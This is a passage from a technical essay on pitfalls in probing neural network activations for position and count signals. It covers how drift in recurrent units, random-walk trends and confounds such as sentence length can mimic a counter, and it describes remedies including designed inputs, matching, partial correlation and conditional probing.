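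The effect is largest when a = 1, so that the unit forgets nothing. Its average is then m × t, a straight line, and its variance around that line is s² × t. Now record the unit at positions 1 to T in many sequences of length T. The variance of the recorded values has two parts. One part, B, comes from differences between the averages at different positions. The other, W, is the average variance among values recorded at the same position:

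B = m²(T² − 1)/12

W = s²(T + 1)/2

R² = B/(B + W)

With m = 0.3 and s = 1, the standard deviation of each input is more than three times its mean. Even so, R² is 0.22 for sequences of 20 steps and 0.60 for sequences of 100. R² rises with sequence length because B grows with the square of T, while W grows only in proportion to T.

A probe that combines many units does much better. If 50 such units have independent noise, averaging them divides W by 50 and leaves B unchanged, which raises R² at 20 steps from 0.22 to 0.93. With 1,000 units and 25 steps, R² would be 0.997. Shi and colleagues obtained 0.990 from the 1,000 cells of their translation encoder, so their figure alone doesn't rule out drift.

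However, assuming independent noise overstates the benefit of averaging. All the units in a layer receive the same words, so an unusual word disturbs many of them at once. If the noise of any two units has a correlation of just 0.1, averaging 50 units gives an R² of 0.71 at 20 steps, and averaging more units cannot raise it above 0.74.

A regression can sometimes get round this limit by weighting the units so that their shared noise cancels. Suppose there are k input symbols and each symbol always adds the same amounts to the units. With a = 1, the state is then a fixed mixture of k running counts, one for each symbol. If there are at least k units and the input weights are random, the regression can almost certainly separate these counts and add them up to get the position. R² is then exactly 1, although the network is untrained and no unit counts time steps. This matters for studies whose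 inputs are brackets or a few letters. English has far more words than a typical layer has units, so the regression can only separate the word counts approximately.

Activations can also encode position when m is zero. The unit's average then stays at zero, so a linear probe cannot detect position, but the variance s² × t still grows, making large values of either sign more common later in the sequence. A probe that squares the activations can detect this growth. With normally distributed inputs and 50 independent units, the sum of the squared activations has an R² of about 0.85 with position over 20 steps. The length of the state vector therefore indicates position, much as the length of an averaged word vector indicates how many words were averaged.

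### How long the unit remembers

When a is below 1, old inputs fade and the average levels off at m/(1 − a). Once it has levelled off, the unit's value no longer depends on position. With m = 0.3 and s = 1 as before, the results are:

| Fraction kept, a | Steps until the average is 95% settled | R², 20 steps | R², 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.0015 | 0.0001 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
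| 1 | Never | 0.22 | 0.60 |

A value of 0.5 is typical of an LSTM before training. To test how long an initial value lasts, Javed, White and Sutton (2021), in *Scalable Online Recurrent Learning Using Columnar Neural Networks*, set the states of untrained LSTMs and GRUs to 1 and fed them zeros for 20 steps. Without bias terms, the states were close to zero within 5 steps. With bias terms, they settled at a nonzero constant. The initial value faded quickly because common ways of choosing random weights put the forget gate at about 0.5, which halves the old value at every step. After five steps, the average in the formula above has moved 97% of the way to its final value, so such a unit distinguishes the first few positions from the rest but hardly distinguishes later positions from each other.

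Javed and colleagues point out that trained cells need not decay, because their forget gates can reach 1. An untrained baseline can therefore understate how much position signal a trained network would have without learning to count, though this is an inference from the arithmetic and not an experimental result. Suppose a language model learns to keep some forget gates almost completely open so that it can remember the subject of a sentence until the verb arrives. The same cells then accumulate whatever else passes through their input gates, and they drift. A copy of the network with random weights forgets too quickly to show this drift, so comparing the two would suggest that training taught the network to track position. In a sense training did produce the signal, but as a by-product of long memory.

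Some newer recurrent networks have long memory from the start, which makes the comparison fairer. Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood (2026), in *Streaming Recurrent Memory*, describe a network whose memory begins training with many decay rates, so some parts forget quickly and others slowly. They also build in a clock, a set of fixed oscillations that the network stores along with each input. In the untrained network, this clock was essential for recalling which symbol had appeared at a given position. A probe that finds time in such a state is therefore detecting a signal that the designers built in.

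### LSTMs, GRUs and linear recurrences

An LSTM has separate gates for keeping old values and adding new ones, so *a* can equal 1 while inputs keep arriving. This lets the LSTM count but also exposes it to the strongest form of drift.

A GRU has a single gate for both jobs:

hₜ = zₜ × hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) × candidate

The new value is a weighted average of the old value and a candidate between −1 and 1, so it stays in that range. A unit that keeps more of its old value takes in less of the candidate, and with zₜ = 1 it ignores its input. As Weiss and colleagues explain, a GRU with finite precision therefore cannot count without limit in one unit. It can count up to some bound by holding its gates at intermediate values, which is harder to learn and to keep stable than pushing a gate fully open or shut. A simple recurrent network with a tanh has a similar problem because its values also stay between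 −1 and 1.

A GRU unit can still drift despite the GRU's limit on counting. If zₜ stays at 0.95, the unit follows the same equation as before, except that each input is multiplied by 0.05. This factor shrinks the average and the noise equally, so R² is still 0.16 at 20 steps, as in the table. The GRU can reproduce every row of the table except the bottom one.

In experiments, LSTMs learned to count better than GRUs. Weiss and colleagues trained one of each to recognise a's followed by equally many b's. The GRU made errors even within its training range, and beyond 38 a's it also accepted strings with one b too many. On 1,000 random test strings, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%. With a block of c's added to the language, the LSTM scored 98.6% and the GRU 86.9%. Plots of the GRU's state showed no clear counting units. In separate experiments, *Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018) also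 found that GRUs count less well than LSTMs.

Many recent recurrent language models, including Mamba-2, update their state by a rule that is close to the one-unit equation. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, write it as

hₜ = Aₜ × hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ × xₜ

Here Aₜ controls what the state keeps and Bₜ controls what it takes in, and in Mamba-2 both depend on the current input. These models have no tanh to limit the state's values. In a Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, the standard deviation of the state's values was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048. Specific layers and parts of layers caused this increase.

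That growth looks more like a side effect than a count the models needed. The larger Mamba-2 models predicted text badly beyond their training length, and Buitrago Ruiz and Gu attribute such failures to kinds of state that did not occur in training. They trained the models a little further, starting each sequence from the final state of a different sequence instead of from zero. The state's spread then stopped growing noticeably after position 2,048, and predictions no longer deteriorated on much longer texts. So the models did better once the state no longer indicated how far past position 2,048 they were.

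Models of this kind also count less reliably than older recurrent networks. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) trained networks to output a running count on sequences of up to 50 items and tested them on sequences of 51 to 100. Simple recurrent networks and LSTMs succeeded at all the tasks, while newer designs such as Mamba and RWKV did worse. The simple networks' success is consistent with the argument about tanh, which concerns counting without limit, because a tanh unit may still be able to represent 100 distinct values. The results also show that a recurrence can be prone to drift and still count poorly.

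### Chance trends in a single sequence

The analysis so far pools many sequences. In pooled data, a unit whose inputs average to zero has no linear relation to position, because its activation trends up in some sequences and down in others, and these trends cancel. Within a single sequence, the unit's activation can still correlate with position.

With a = 1 and m = 0, the unit performs a random walk: it sums steps that are equally likely to go up or down. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, found that fitting a straight line in time to such a series gives an R² of around 0.44. A random walk wanders slowly, so its early values usually differ from its late ones, and a sloping line picks up part of that difference. The R² stays about the same in a longer series because the walk also wanders further.

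Conventional tests for a trend do not solve this problem. Nelson and Kang found that these tests are strongly biased towards detecting a trend where none exists. Subtracting the fitted line does not fully solve it either, because they also found that two unrelated random walks can still appear correlated after detrending.

A plot of one unit over one sentence is therefore weak evidence that the unit tracks position, particularly if a researcher picked it from a thousand because it rose steadily. To check for this, a researcher can fit the line on some sequences and score it on others, where a chance trend is as likely to run against the line as with it. Systematic drift, with m different from zero, would pass this check.

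Other targets, such as the number of open brackets, go up and down without a lasting trend. They too can give misleading results when they change slowly. Ten successive tokens at a similar depth, with the unit at a similar value throughout, amount to little more than one observation. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would leave as much room for a chance correlation. Let p be the correlation between successive values of the unit, and q the correlation between successive values of the target. For two unrelated series whose correlations fade by a constant factor per step, the effective size of a sample of n tokens is approximately

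n(1 − pq)/(1 + pq)

If p and q are both 0.95, then 1,000 tokens count as only about 51 independent ones. With 1,000 independent tokens, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation beyond 0.06 in either direction. With 51, that limit rises to about 0.28. A standard significance test treats all 1,000 tokens as independent, so it marks many chance correlations as significant.

The formula depends on the two correlations only through their product, pq. If either series is not correlated with its own past values, pq is zero and the sample keeps its full size. A slowly changing unit is therefore harmless when the target varies randomly from step to step, so an experimenter who controls the inputs can avoid the problem by shuffling the target. Position cannot be shuffled because it always advances in order. The formula also does not cover position or random walks, because it applies only to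 series that keep returning to a fixed average.

### False discoveries in brain recordings

Neuroscientists have met this problem too. Many studies had reported that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent "action values", the rewards an animal expects from each of its possible actions. Researchers estimated these values from the animal's choices and tested whether each neuron's firing rate followed one of them. Between 10% and 40% of striatal neurons passed this test. But action values change slowly as the animal learns, and firing rates can also change slowly for reasons unrelated to learning.

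Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates followed random walks and paired them with action values from a separate simulation. The usual analysis classified 42% of these neurons as representing action values, when slightly under 10% would be expected by chance. It classified the same proportion of simulated neurons that really did represent action values, so that proportion did not distinguish the two cases.

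Real neurons gave similar results when Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein compared them with action values from simulated experiments that the animals had never taken part in:

| Neurons | Classified as representing unrelated action values |
|---|---|
| Simulated random walks | 42% |
| Motor cortex of a monkey | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |
| Two reward-related areas of rats' brains | 43% |

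Doubling the length of the simulated experiment did not lower the rate of false discoveries. For random walks, more trials should raise the rate, because the significance threshold becomes easier to pass as the sample grows. The pair then compared the recordings in the last row with action values from the rats' own sessions. The usual method classified 32% as action-value neurons. When they instead used a null distribution suited to slow signals, by requiring each neuron to match its own session better than other sessions, 3.6% passed.

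Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, reanalysed recordings from their earlier experiments. When they simulated neurons that drifted only as much as their real ones, the simplest test flagged just over 10% of them, compared with the 5% expected by chance. This was a much smaller inflation than with random walks. Several stricter tests brought the rate down to chance, and most of the brain areas they studied still showed action-value signals under those tests. They also argued that comparing sessions can be too strict, because their sessions followed similar reward schedules. Action values from one session therefore resembled those from another, and a neuron that really represented value could match both.

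Both groups accept that the ordinary test overstates the evidence. They disagree about how much signal remains after the correction, which depends on how slowly the neurons change. For hidden units, too, the remaining signal depends on how slowly their activations change. A researcher can directly measure the correlation between a unit's successive activations, and a forget gate near 1 is a sign that this correlation will be high.

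### Random encoders and decoders that keep time

Researchers can use untrained recurrent encoders to measure how much length information an architecture supplies. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) turned sentences into vectors with several encoders that used pretrained word vectors but kept their own weights random. They then tested whether a classifier could tell from each vector which of six length ranges the sentence fell into.

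| Encoder | Trained? | Accuracy on sentence length |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled word vectors | No | 60.5% |
| Pooled random projections of word vectors | No | 64.4% |
| LSTM with random weights | No | 72.8% |
| Echo state network | No | 78.8% |
| SkipThought | Yes, to predict neighbouring sentences | 79.9% |
| InferSent | Yes, to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 80.6% |

An echo state network is a random recurrent network whose weights are usually scaled so that the influence of old inputs fades. Here the untrained network came within two percentage points of the best trained encoder. Wieting and Kiela had tuned several of its settings, such as the scale of the weights, for other tasks, and they suggest that this tuning explains much of its general advantage over the random LSTM.

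Recurrence accounts for only part of these scores. The second row involves no recurrent state and still reaches 64.4%. Pooling, which reduces the vectors for all the words to one vector, can itself reveal sentence length. The random LSTM and the echo state network kept the largest value that each unit reached during the sentence, and a longer sentence gives a unit more chances to reach a high value. The largest of 10 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, and the largest of 20 averages 1.87. A probe can learn to use that difference even if each unit has settled completely after five steps, so the random LSTM's 72.8% does not measure drift alone.

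The figure is close to the 73.3% that Conneau and colleagues found for their random LSTM, but the two studies disagree about the effect of training. In Conneau's study, training the network to judge whether one sentence follows from another made length slightly harder to decode. In the later study, InferSent, which was trained on the same kind of task, scored almost eight points higher than the random LSTM. The details of the encoder and the classifier evidently matter as much as the training does.

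A decoder, which produces its output one item at a time, can carry a much sharper time signal. In *Recursive Decoding*, Setzler, Howland and Phillips (2022) trained LSTM decoders to turn a command such as "walk to the red circle" into a series of moves on a grid. The standard decoder received the grid once, in its starting state, before producing the whole series. A second version received an updated grid after every move, which showed its progress so far.

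In the standard decoder, states from the same time step formed tight clusters. A small neural network used as a probe could predict the time step to within one step 99.54% of the time, compared with 22.43% for the decoder with the updated grid. Setzler and colleagues conclude that the standard decoder encodes the time step because it has to infer the agent's location from the number of moves made. The other decoder can get the location from the grid.

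Drift could also explain at least part of the difference. The standard decoder receives almost the same information about the grid at every step, so in the one-unit equation m is large and s is small. Updating the grid makes the inputs more varied and should weaken the drift. The experiment does not distinguish this explanation from theirs, because they did not test an untrained decoder. Both decoders used the same LSTM design, so the result does show that recurrence alone does not guarantee a strong time signal.

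The results on longer outputs are more telling. Training included at most 15 moves. When the task required more, the standard decoder produced the right series only 2.10% of the time, compared with 84.42% for the other version. Its answers usually had the right structure and direction but too few moves. Beyond step 15, its states gathered in one small region, away from most of its earlier states. The signal that identified the time step almost perfectly within the training range was of little use for counting outside it.

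### Telling a counter from drift

In the one-unit equation, a counter has a = 1 and s = 0, so every step adds the same amount. Real units lie between this and loose drift. The best single unit in Shi and colleagues' second layer has an R² of 0.894. If drift with a = 1 over 25 steps produced that value, m would have to be about 1.5 times s. Such a unit takes fairly regular steps, and whether to call it a counter depends on how it behaves when the words, events or lengths change.

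A unit that counts tokens should rise by the same amount for "the" as for "unhappy". Researchers can check this by recording the unit's change at each token and testing whether it depends on the word. They can also compare different kinds of text. If a unit rises by an average of m = 0.3 per token on news stories and m = 0.6 on recipes, a probe fitted to the news stories will on average place the tenth word of a recipe at position 20.

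Mamba-2 shows this sort of dependence. *Mamba Modulation* (2025) reports the largest state norm (vector length) in a 1.3-billion-parameter model processing two collections of text. At about 4,000 tokens, the norm was 893 for mathematical writing but 166 for books. By 8,000 tokens, it had reached 876 for books. After that, it levelled off between 1,100 and 1,250 for both collections. A token count would have been the same for both and kept growing.

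Drift and counting also produce different errors. Drift adds up independent noise, so with a = 1 the spread of a unit's values grows with the square root of the position. With m = 0.3 and s = 1, the typical error is 17 tokens at position 25 and 33 at position 100. A counter whose step is 0.99 instead of 1 also accumulates error, but the error is the same in every sequence of the same length.

This check has to use words that were not used to fit the probe. In the example with an alphabet of k symbols, the regression found a weighted sum that rises by exactly 1 for each symbol, so the probe would pass a test that used those same symbols. A new symbol would change the sum by some other amount, and the probe would fail.

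A count of words in the current line should return to zero at a newline, and a count of open brackets should fall when a bracket closes. Activation that only drifts from the start of the sequence does neither. But a reset doesn't prove that a unit counts, because a newline may clear the unit for some other reason, and its activation may then drift until the next newline. If the unit counts words, its activation must also change by the same amount at each word between resets.

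Chang and Bisk designed tasks that separate a count from the time since the start of the sequence. In one, the sequence begins with an arbitrary number and the network has to continue counting from there, so the same answer is correct at different positions. In another, the input mixes up to ten kinds of symbol and the network has to count each kind separately. A third requires the count modulo 10, which returns to zero after every ten items. A single signal that rises with time cannot solve any of these tasks. The tasks test the network's outputs, but a probe could use the same sequences, with the correct answers as its targets.

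**Accuracy beyond the training lengths.** With a = 0.95, the unit's average is already 99.4% settled at step 100, so it is nearly the same at step 200. A probe fitted to short sequences will therefore give position estimates that are much too low for long ones. A counter keeps rising in equal steps, so the same probe should stay accurate far beyond the training range, as in the LSTM of Weiss and colleagues, until small errors build up.

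Failure on longer sequences is good evidence against a counter that works at any length, but it doesn't rule out one that works only within a limited range, as a counter in a GRU might. Success is harder to interpret, because a unit with a = 1 and a steady m also rises linearly on average. That unit will pass if the score depends on the average prediction over many sequences, but fail if each prediction has to be close to the true count.

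## Separating the property from features that go with it

Drift is only one of the signals that can be mistaken for a position or a count. The later words of a sentence differ from the earlier ones in many ways, and a unit that tracks any of these differences will correlate with position. A confound is a feature that varies with the target property and could produce the same result.

Kalm and Norris (2017), in *Reading positional codes with fMRI*, argued that brain scans can reveal an item's position in a sequence through other signals that change with it. People memorising a list hold more items in memory at the third item than at the second. Their sensory areas also adapt, changing their response as similar stimuli follow one another. Time passes, and in animal experiments the reward gets closer. Kalm and Norris therefore distinguished a positional "read-out", which an experimenter can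 extract from any of these signals, from a dedicated code that the brain uses to keep items in order.

Kalm and Norris scanned the brains of people who saw or heard lists of three items. A linear classifier could predict an item's position in the list from activity in the sensory cortex, but that activity had changed uniformly across the whole region, as adaptation would cause. When Kalm and Norris subtracted the region's average from each response and rescaled the result, the effect of position was no longer significant.

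This correction works only if the unwanted signal shifts every measurement equally. In the visual cortex, pictures activated one group of measurement points and suppressed another, and both effects changed along the list. A classifier could decode a picture's position in the list from the difference between the two groups. Drift in a recurrent network is also uneven because each unit weights its inputs differently, so subtracting the layer's average activation at each step will not remove it.

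Kalm and Norris also simulated a brain region that stored only the identity of each item in a list. The region added each new item's pattern to a fading copy of the earlier ones, much as a leaky hidden unit does. Total activity grew along the list, so a classifier could read position from it. When they used a weighted average instead of a sum, total activity stayed level and the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. Even then, patterns from neighbouring positions resembled each other more than patterns from distant ones. Several earlier studies had taken that gradient as a sign of a positional code.

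### What changes along a sentence

Most of these confounds have a counterpart in neural networks, and language adds others:

| Feature | Why it varies with word position | Inputs that help to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Token index, or elapsed time steps | Every word takes at least one step | Words that split into different numbers of tokens |
| Memory load | More words have arrived that the network may need later | Lists in which only marked items matter |
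| Adaptation | A unit's response may settle as similar inputs continue | Sequences that switch to a new kind of input at different points |
| Word frequency | Common words such as "the" favour some positions | The same words in shuffled order |
| Syntactic role | English subjects usually come before objects | Sentences with different word orders |
| Nearness to the end | At a fixed length, every word brings the end closer | Sentences of different lengths |

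The last confound can be perfectly correlated with the property. In the recall task described earlier, every sequence had 300 items, so 200 always remained after the first 100. A regression for the number of items still to come therefore has the same R² as one for the number seen so far, and the same weights with their signs reversed.

### Inputs that vary the features independently

The strongest remedy is to choose inputs in which the two features are unrelated. For example, to test whether a unit counts "the" or tracks position, a researcher can build word lists that contain "the" 0 to 9 times in the first 11 to 20 words, using each of the 100 combinations equally often. The correlation between count and position is then exactly zero, compared with 0.87 in the sample sentence at the start.

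A third feature, the number of words other than "the", can still confound the result. It equals position minus the count of "the", so in this design it correlates with position at 0.71 and with the count at −0.71. A unit that tracks the number of other words would have an R² of 0.50 with the count of "the", even though it does not count "the". No choice of inputs can make all three features independent, because any two of them determine the third, so researchers have to compare the unit's scores on all three.

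Some properties can occur only in certain combinations with other features. In a string made only of brackets, each symbol raises or lowers the nesting depth by one, so depth and position are always both odd or both even. A researcher can bring the correlation between them to zero but cannot make them independent.

Kalm and Norris argue that no experiment can completely separate position from the processes that accompany it in the brain, because any list takes time and fills memory. Researchers who study networks have more freedom, since they can insert filler tokens, which add time steps without adding words, or start a count from an arbitrary number, as Chang and Bisk did. But unusual inputs may put the network into states it never reaches on ordinary text. For example, a unit that tracks position in sentences may not track it in a random list of words.

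### Comparison within fixed values

When researchers cannot design the inputs, they can group existing ones by the feature they want to rule out. For example, if they compare only tokens at position 12, differences in position cannot explain a probe's success at predicting a count. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* used this control by fitting a separate probe at each position.

An informal experiment with GPT-2 Small, an early language model, used the same idea to separate word position from token position. Each prompt had a fixed opening followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each. A linear classifier predicted each word's position among the seven from the activations at the word's last token, a third of the way through the model. The training and test prompts used different words. Among tokens at the same token position, the classifier's guesses leaned clearly towards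 the correct word position, so token position alone does not explain its success. It did best on the early words and much worse on the later ones.

A simpler cue, whether the token begins with a space, could explain part of this result. In these prompts, the first token of every word begins with a space. If a word's last token begins with a space, the word is only one token long, which makes it more likely that several words came before it. When the fifth token after the opening ends a word, that word is equally likely to be the second or the third, and the best guess from position alone is right 45% of the time. A classifier that also uses whether the token begins with a space can be right 67% of the time, even if the activations contain no count of words.

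Holding the confound constant also changes what the score means. If a count has a correlation of 0.90 with position, only 19% of its variance remains, on average, once position is fixed. An R² computed within positions describes only that remaining variance, so it is not comparable to an R² computed over all positions.

Matching also discards data. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of predicting physical strength from brain scans, with sex as the confound. If researchers keep only men and women of equal strength, they lose many of the strongest and weakest people, and the model learns from a narrower range. Similarly, researchers who match high and low counts at the same position lose most early positions, where every count is low.

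A probe trained on matched data may therefore do worse simply because it had fewer examples. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, show how to check for this. They trained a language model on facts about one set of people under invented names, then on facts about another set, and found that a linear probe could classify names by set from the activations. Because the probe might have relied on something simple, such as the overall size of the activations, they divided the range of each of six activation statistics into bins and kept equal numbers of early and late names in every combination of bins. They also trained probes on random subsets of the same size as the matched data. Matching reduced accuracy more than random removal did at only two or three of the last ten tokens in the prompt.

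### Partial correlation

A weaker remedy keeps all the data and removes the confound by calculation. To control for position, a researcher fits one straight line that predicts the unit's activation from position and another that predicts the count from position. The partial correlation is the correlation between what the two lines leave unexplained. It can be computed directly from the three ordinary correlations:

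partial correlation = (r(unit, count) − r(unit, position) × r(count, position)) / √((1 − r(unit, position)²) × (1 − r(count, position)²))

Suppose a unit correlates with the count at 0.80 and with position at 0.85, and the count correlates with position at 0.90. If the unit were related to the count only through position, its correlation with the count would be 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765. The observed 0.80 exceeds this by just 0.035:

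(0.80 − 0.765) / √(0.2775 × 0.19) = 0.035 / 0.230 ≈ 0.15

Controlling for position reduces the correlation between the unit and the count from 0.80 to 0.15. The square of 0.15 is about 0.02, so the count accounts for about 2% of the variance in the unit that position does not account for. Controlling for the count instead leaves a correlation of 0.50 between the unit and position. These figures fit a unit that encodes position better than one that encodes the count.

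The partial correlation is also fragile when two features are this closely related. If the unit's correlation with the count had been 0.75 instead of 0.80, the partial correlation would have been −0.07 instead of 0.15. Distinguishing a partial correlation of 0.15 from zero at the usual significance level takes about 170 independent observations, and many more tokens if they come from the same few sequences.

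Researchers can apply the same correction to the activations before fitting a probe. *Family lexicon*, a study of how the brain responds to the names of people and places, controlled the length of famous names by selecting suitable ones. The researchers could not choose the names of each participant's friends and relatives, so for these they fitted a regression from name length to brain activity on the training data, then subtracted its predictions from both the training and test data. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* used this method to remove eight confounds at once from magnetic recordings of the brain.

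### What statistical control leaves behind

Partial correlation removes only the confound that the researcher measured. A researcher can measure position exactly by counting tokens, but that count may not be the actual confound.

Suppose the unit follows token position and has no other connection with the count, so the correct partial correlation is zero. The researcher instead controls for word position, which has a correlation of 0.95 with token position and is related to the unit and the count only through token position. With the other correlations as before, the partial correlation is 0.24, which is entirely spurious but larger than the 0.15 in the worked example.

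Collecting more data does not reduce the spurious 0.24, and it makes it easier to detect. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, studied this problem in the social sciences, where researchers often control for traits that they measure imperfectly. They found that false positives were most common with large samples and moderately reliable measurements, and that the error rate sometimes approached 100%. Probing studies are especially exposed to this problem because they often have more than 100,000 tokens.

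Curved relations cause a similar error, because the calculation removes only the linear effect of position. The number of different words in a text rises quickly at first and then more slowly, as words start to repeat. The average of a leaky unit also rises quickly and then levels off. Subtracting a straight line from each leaves a bend in the same place, and the bends correlate. If both quantities are quadratic functions of position, the partial correlation is 1 or −1, even though position determines both completely. With enough sequences, researchers can avoid this error by subtracting the average at each position instead of a straight line, which again compares tokens at the same position.

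Controlling for a third variable can also remove too much. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (2025) points out that the correlations and the test can be the same whether that variable is a confound or an intermediate step. For example, a network might estimate how many times "the" has occurred from its position in the text, measured by the number of words so far. Position would then be an intermediate step, and controlling for it would remove the signal that the network relies on.

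### Counting propositions in sentence embeddings

Li, Wu and Cui (2026), in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, applied both partial correlation and matching to the number of propositions in a sentence, which is closely tied to the sentence's length. A proposition is a minimal unit of meaning, and most sentences contain several. The sentences came from Wikipedia, and three annotators had divided each one into propositions. Li and colleagues fitted linear probes with a ridge penalty on 5,062 sentence embeddings, which represent a whole sentence as one vector, and tested them on 539 others. They did this for three embedding models, one from 2021 (MiniLM) and two from 2025 (Qwen3).

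They measured rank correlation, which shows how well a prediction orders the sentences. They also formed 2,341 pairs of test sentences with the same number of tokens but different numbers of propositions, and checked how often each method gave the higher number to the sentence with more propositions. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Predictor | Rank correlation | After controlling for token count | Equal-length pairs in the right order |
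|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | 0.810 | – | – |
| Probe on MiniLM | 0.827 | 0.490 | 69.8% |
| Probe on Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.768 | 0.399 | 66.9% |
| Probe on Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.789 | 0.455 | 71.0% |
| Rules based on parts of speech | 0.659 | −0.179 | 41.6% |
| Rules that count predicates | 0.570 | −0.064 | 48.3% |

In the first column, counting tokens does better than two of the three probes. Once length is controlled for, only the probes still correlate positively with the number of propositions. The rule-based counters, one of which reimplements a tool from psycholinguistics, measure little other than length.

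The equal-length pairs make this result much more convincing, because a predictor cannot use token count to order two sentences with the same number of tokens, even if token count and the number of propositions are related nonlinearly. But the study did not control for other differences between such sentences, such as the number of commas. The probes also predicted 1.5 to 2.3 propositions too few for the longest tenth of the sentences.

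Li and colleagues also describe a pilot study they had to retract. It used only 48 sentences and rescaled the embeddings with statistics from the test sentences, which let the probe recover the answers. Its figures looked plausible, but the larger study reversed all three of its conclusions.

### Combinations held out of training

Researchers can distinguish a property from a feature correlated with it by testing the probe on data in which the two are related differently. Suppose they train a probe to predict the count of "the" on texts in which every tenth word is "the", then test it on texts in which every twentieth word is. The probe will stay accurate if it relies on the count, but it will predict twice the true count if it relies on position.

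Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reports a case from research on whether language models represent truth. A classifier given only the wording of statements, and no activations, learned to tell true from false statements of the form "one number is larger than another" with 99% accuracy. On statements with "smaller" in place of "larger", it got every answer wrong because the cues it had learned now indicated the opposite answer. A published probe on the activations of the language model Llama-2-13B was right only 7% of the time on the same test, so it had apparently also learned something whose relation to truth reversed.

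When the training data included both kinds of statement, the cue was no longer reliable, so the probe had to use something else. The probe was 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, while the classifier that saw only the wording was at chance. Such success rules out cues that stop matching the property in the new combinations. Any cue that matches the property in both training and testing can still explain it.

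### Neighbouring words

The remedies so far require researchers to think of the confound first. *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2020) describes one that is easy to overlook. A network mixes information from the surrounding words into each word's activations, so a probe that receives the activations for a single word can still use information from the rest of the sentence, though researchers had often assumed it could not.

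Kunz and Kuhlmann trained small neural networks as probes to predict a nearby word from the activations for one word, choosing from 8,282 words. In the transformer BERT, probes on the best layers identified the next word 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2% of the time. Accuracy was 24.2% for words two places away and 14.7% for words three places away. Probes on BERT's initial word vectors, which don't yet contain any context, were right between 6% and 12% of the time. In ELMo, which is built from LSTMs, probes on the best layer identified each adjacent word about 44% of the time.

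A probe might predict grammatical structure simply by recognising the neighbouring words. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis and argue that any study claiming to find linguistic structure should be able to reject it. The usual baselines are not enough to do this. The initial word vectors contain no information about neighbouring words, so a probe that does better on the trained network than on these vectors shows only that context helps. A network with random weights does mix in information about the neighbours, but a probe may do better on the trained network simply because training helps preserve that information.

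A probe for position or count may also succeed by using features that go with the property. A capitalised "The" usually starts a sentence, so a probe that detects one nearby can predict a low position in the sentence. A run of closing brackets gives some information about nesting depth. A researcher can measure how much such cues explain by training a probe on the neighbouring words alone and comparing its accuracy with that of a probe trained on the activations.

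### Conditional probing

Subtracting a probe's score on the confound from its score on the activations can give a misleading measure of what the activations add, as Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) explain in *Conditional probing*. Most English words have only one common part of speech, so the word itself is usually enough to predict it. If a layer stored the part of speech only for ambiguous words, a probe on that layer would score lower than a probe on the words. The difference would be negative, even though the layer would contain exactly the information that the words lack.

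Conditional probing gives the confound to both probes:

gain = score(confound and activations together) − score(confound alone)

In conditional probing, the activations need to supply only what the baseline lacks. Hewitt and colleagues used the initial word vectors as the baseline and measured part-of-speech information in bits. Subtracting the baseline's score from each layer's score gave 0.20 bits for ELMo's first LSTM layer and 0.16 for its second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the second layer's apparent deficit was information that the word vectors already had. In the transformer RoBERTa, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers, but the information that the word vectors lacked persisted much deeper into the network.

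*Confounds in neuroimaging* advises against giving a decoder the confound as an input, because the decoder will then use information that researchers want to exclude. Conditional probing avoids this problem by giving the confound to both probes and counting only the difference in their performance as evidence.

For the unit in the worked example, position alone predicts the count with an R² of 0.81. Adding the unit raises this to about 0.814, a gain of 0.004 out of a possible 0.19, or about 2%.

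### Floors and ceilings

Garg builds that limit into the score. The floor is the best score that a chosen set of simple inputs can reach, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input could reach. A probe's result is then the share of the distance between them that it covers:

share = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The highest R² a probe can reach is 1 for a count, because the input determines the count exactly, but lower for the number of words remaining, because the network has not yet received the rest of the sentence. If position alone predicts a count with an R² of 0.81, a probe with an R² of 0.90 improves on position by 0.09 out of a possible 0.19, or 47%.

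The single unit in the worked example has an R² of 0.64 with the count, which is below the floor and gives a share of −0.89. This score gives no evidence that the unit encodes anything beyond position, but it doesn't rule out that the unit has information about the count. Garg proves that, apart from estimation error, this share can understate what activations add to the simple inputs but cannot overstate it. Dividing the gain from conditional probing by the same distance gives a fairer figure, here 0.004/0.19 or about 2%, which is the square of the partial correlation.

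When the data changes, a probe's R² can fall because the ceiling has fallen, even if the representation is no worse. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies and probed them for the total precision of those studies. On a new kind of data, R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about the target, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe's R² was 78% of the way from floor to ceiling on the original data and 82% on the new data.

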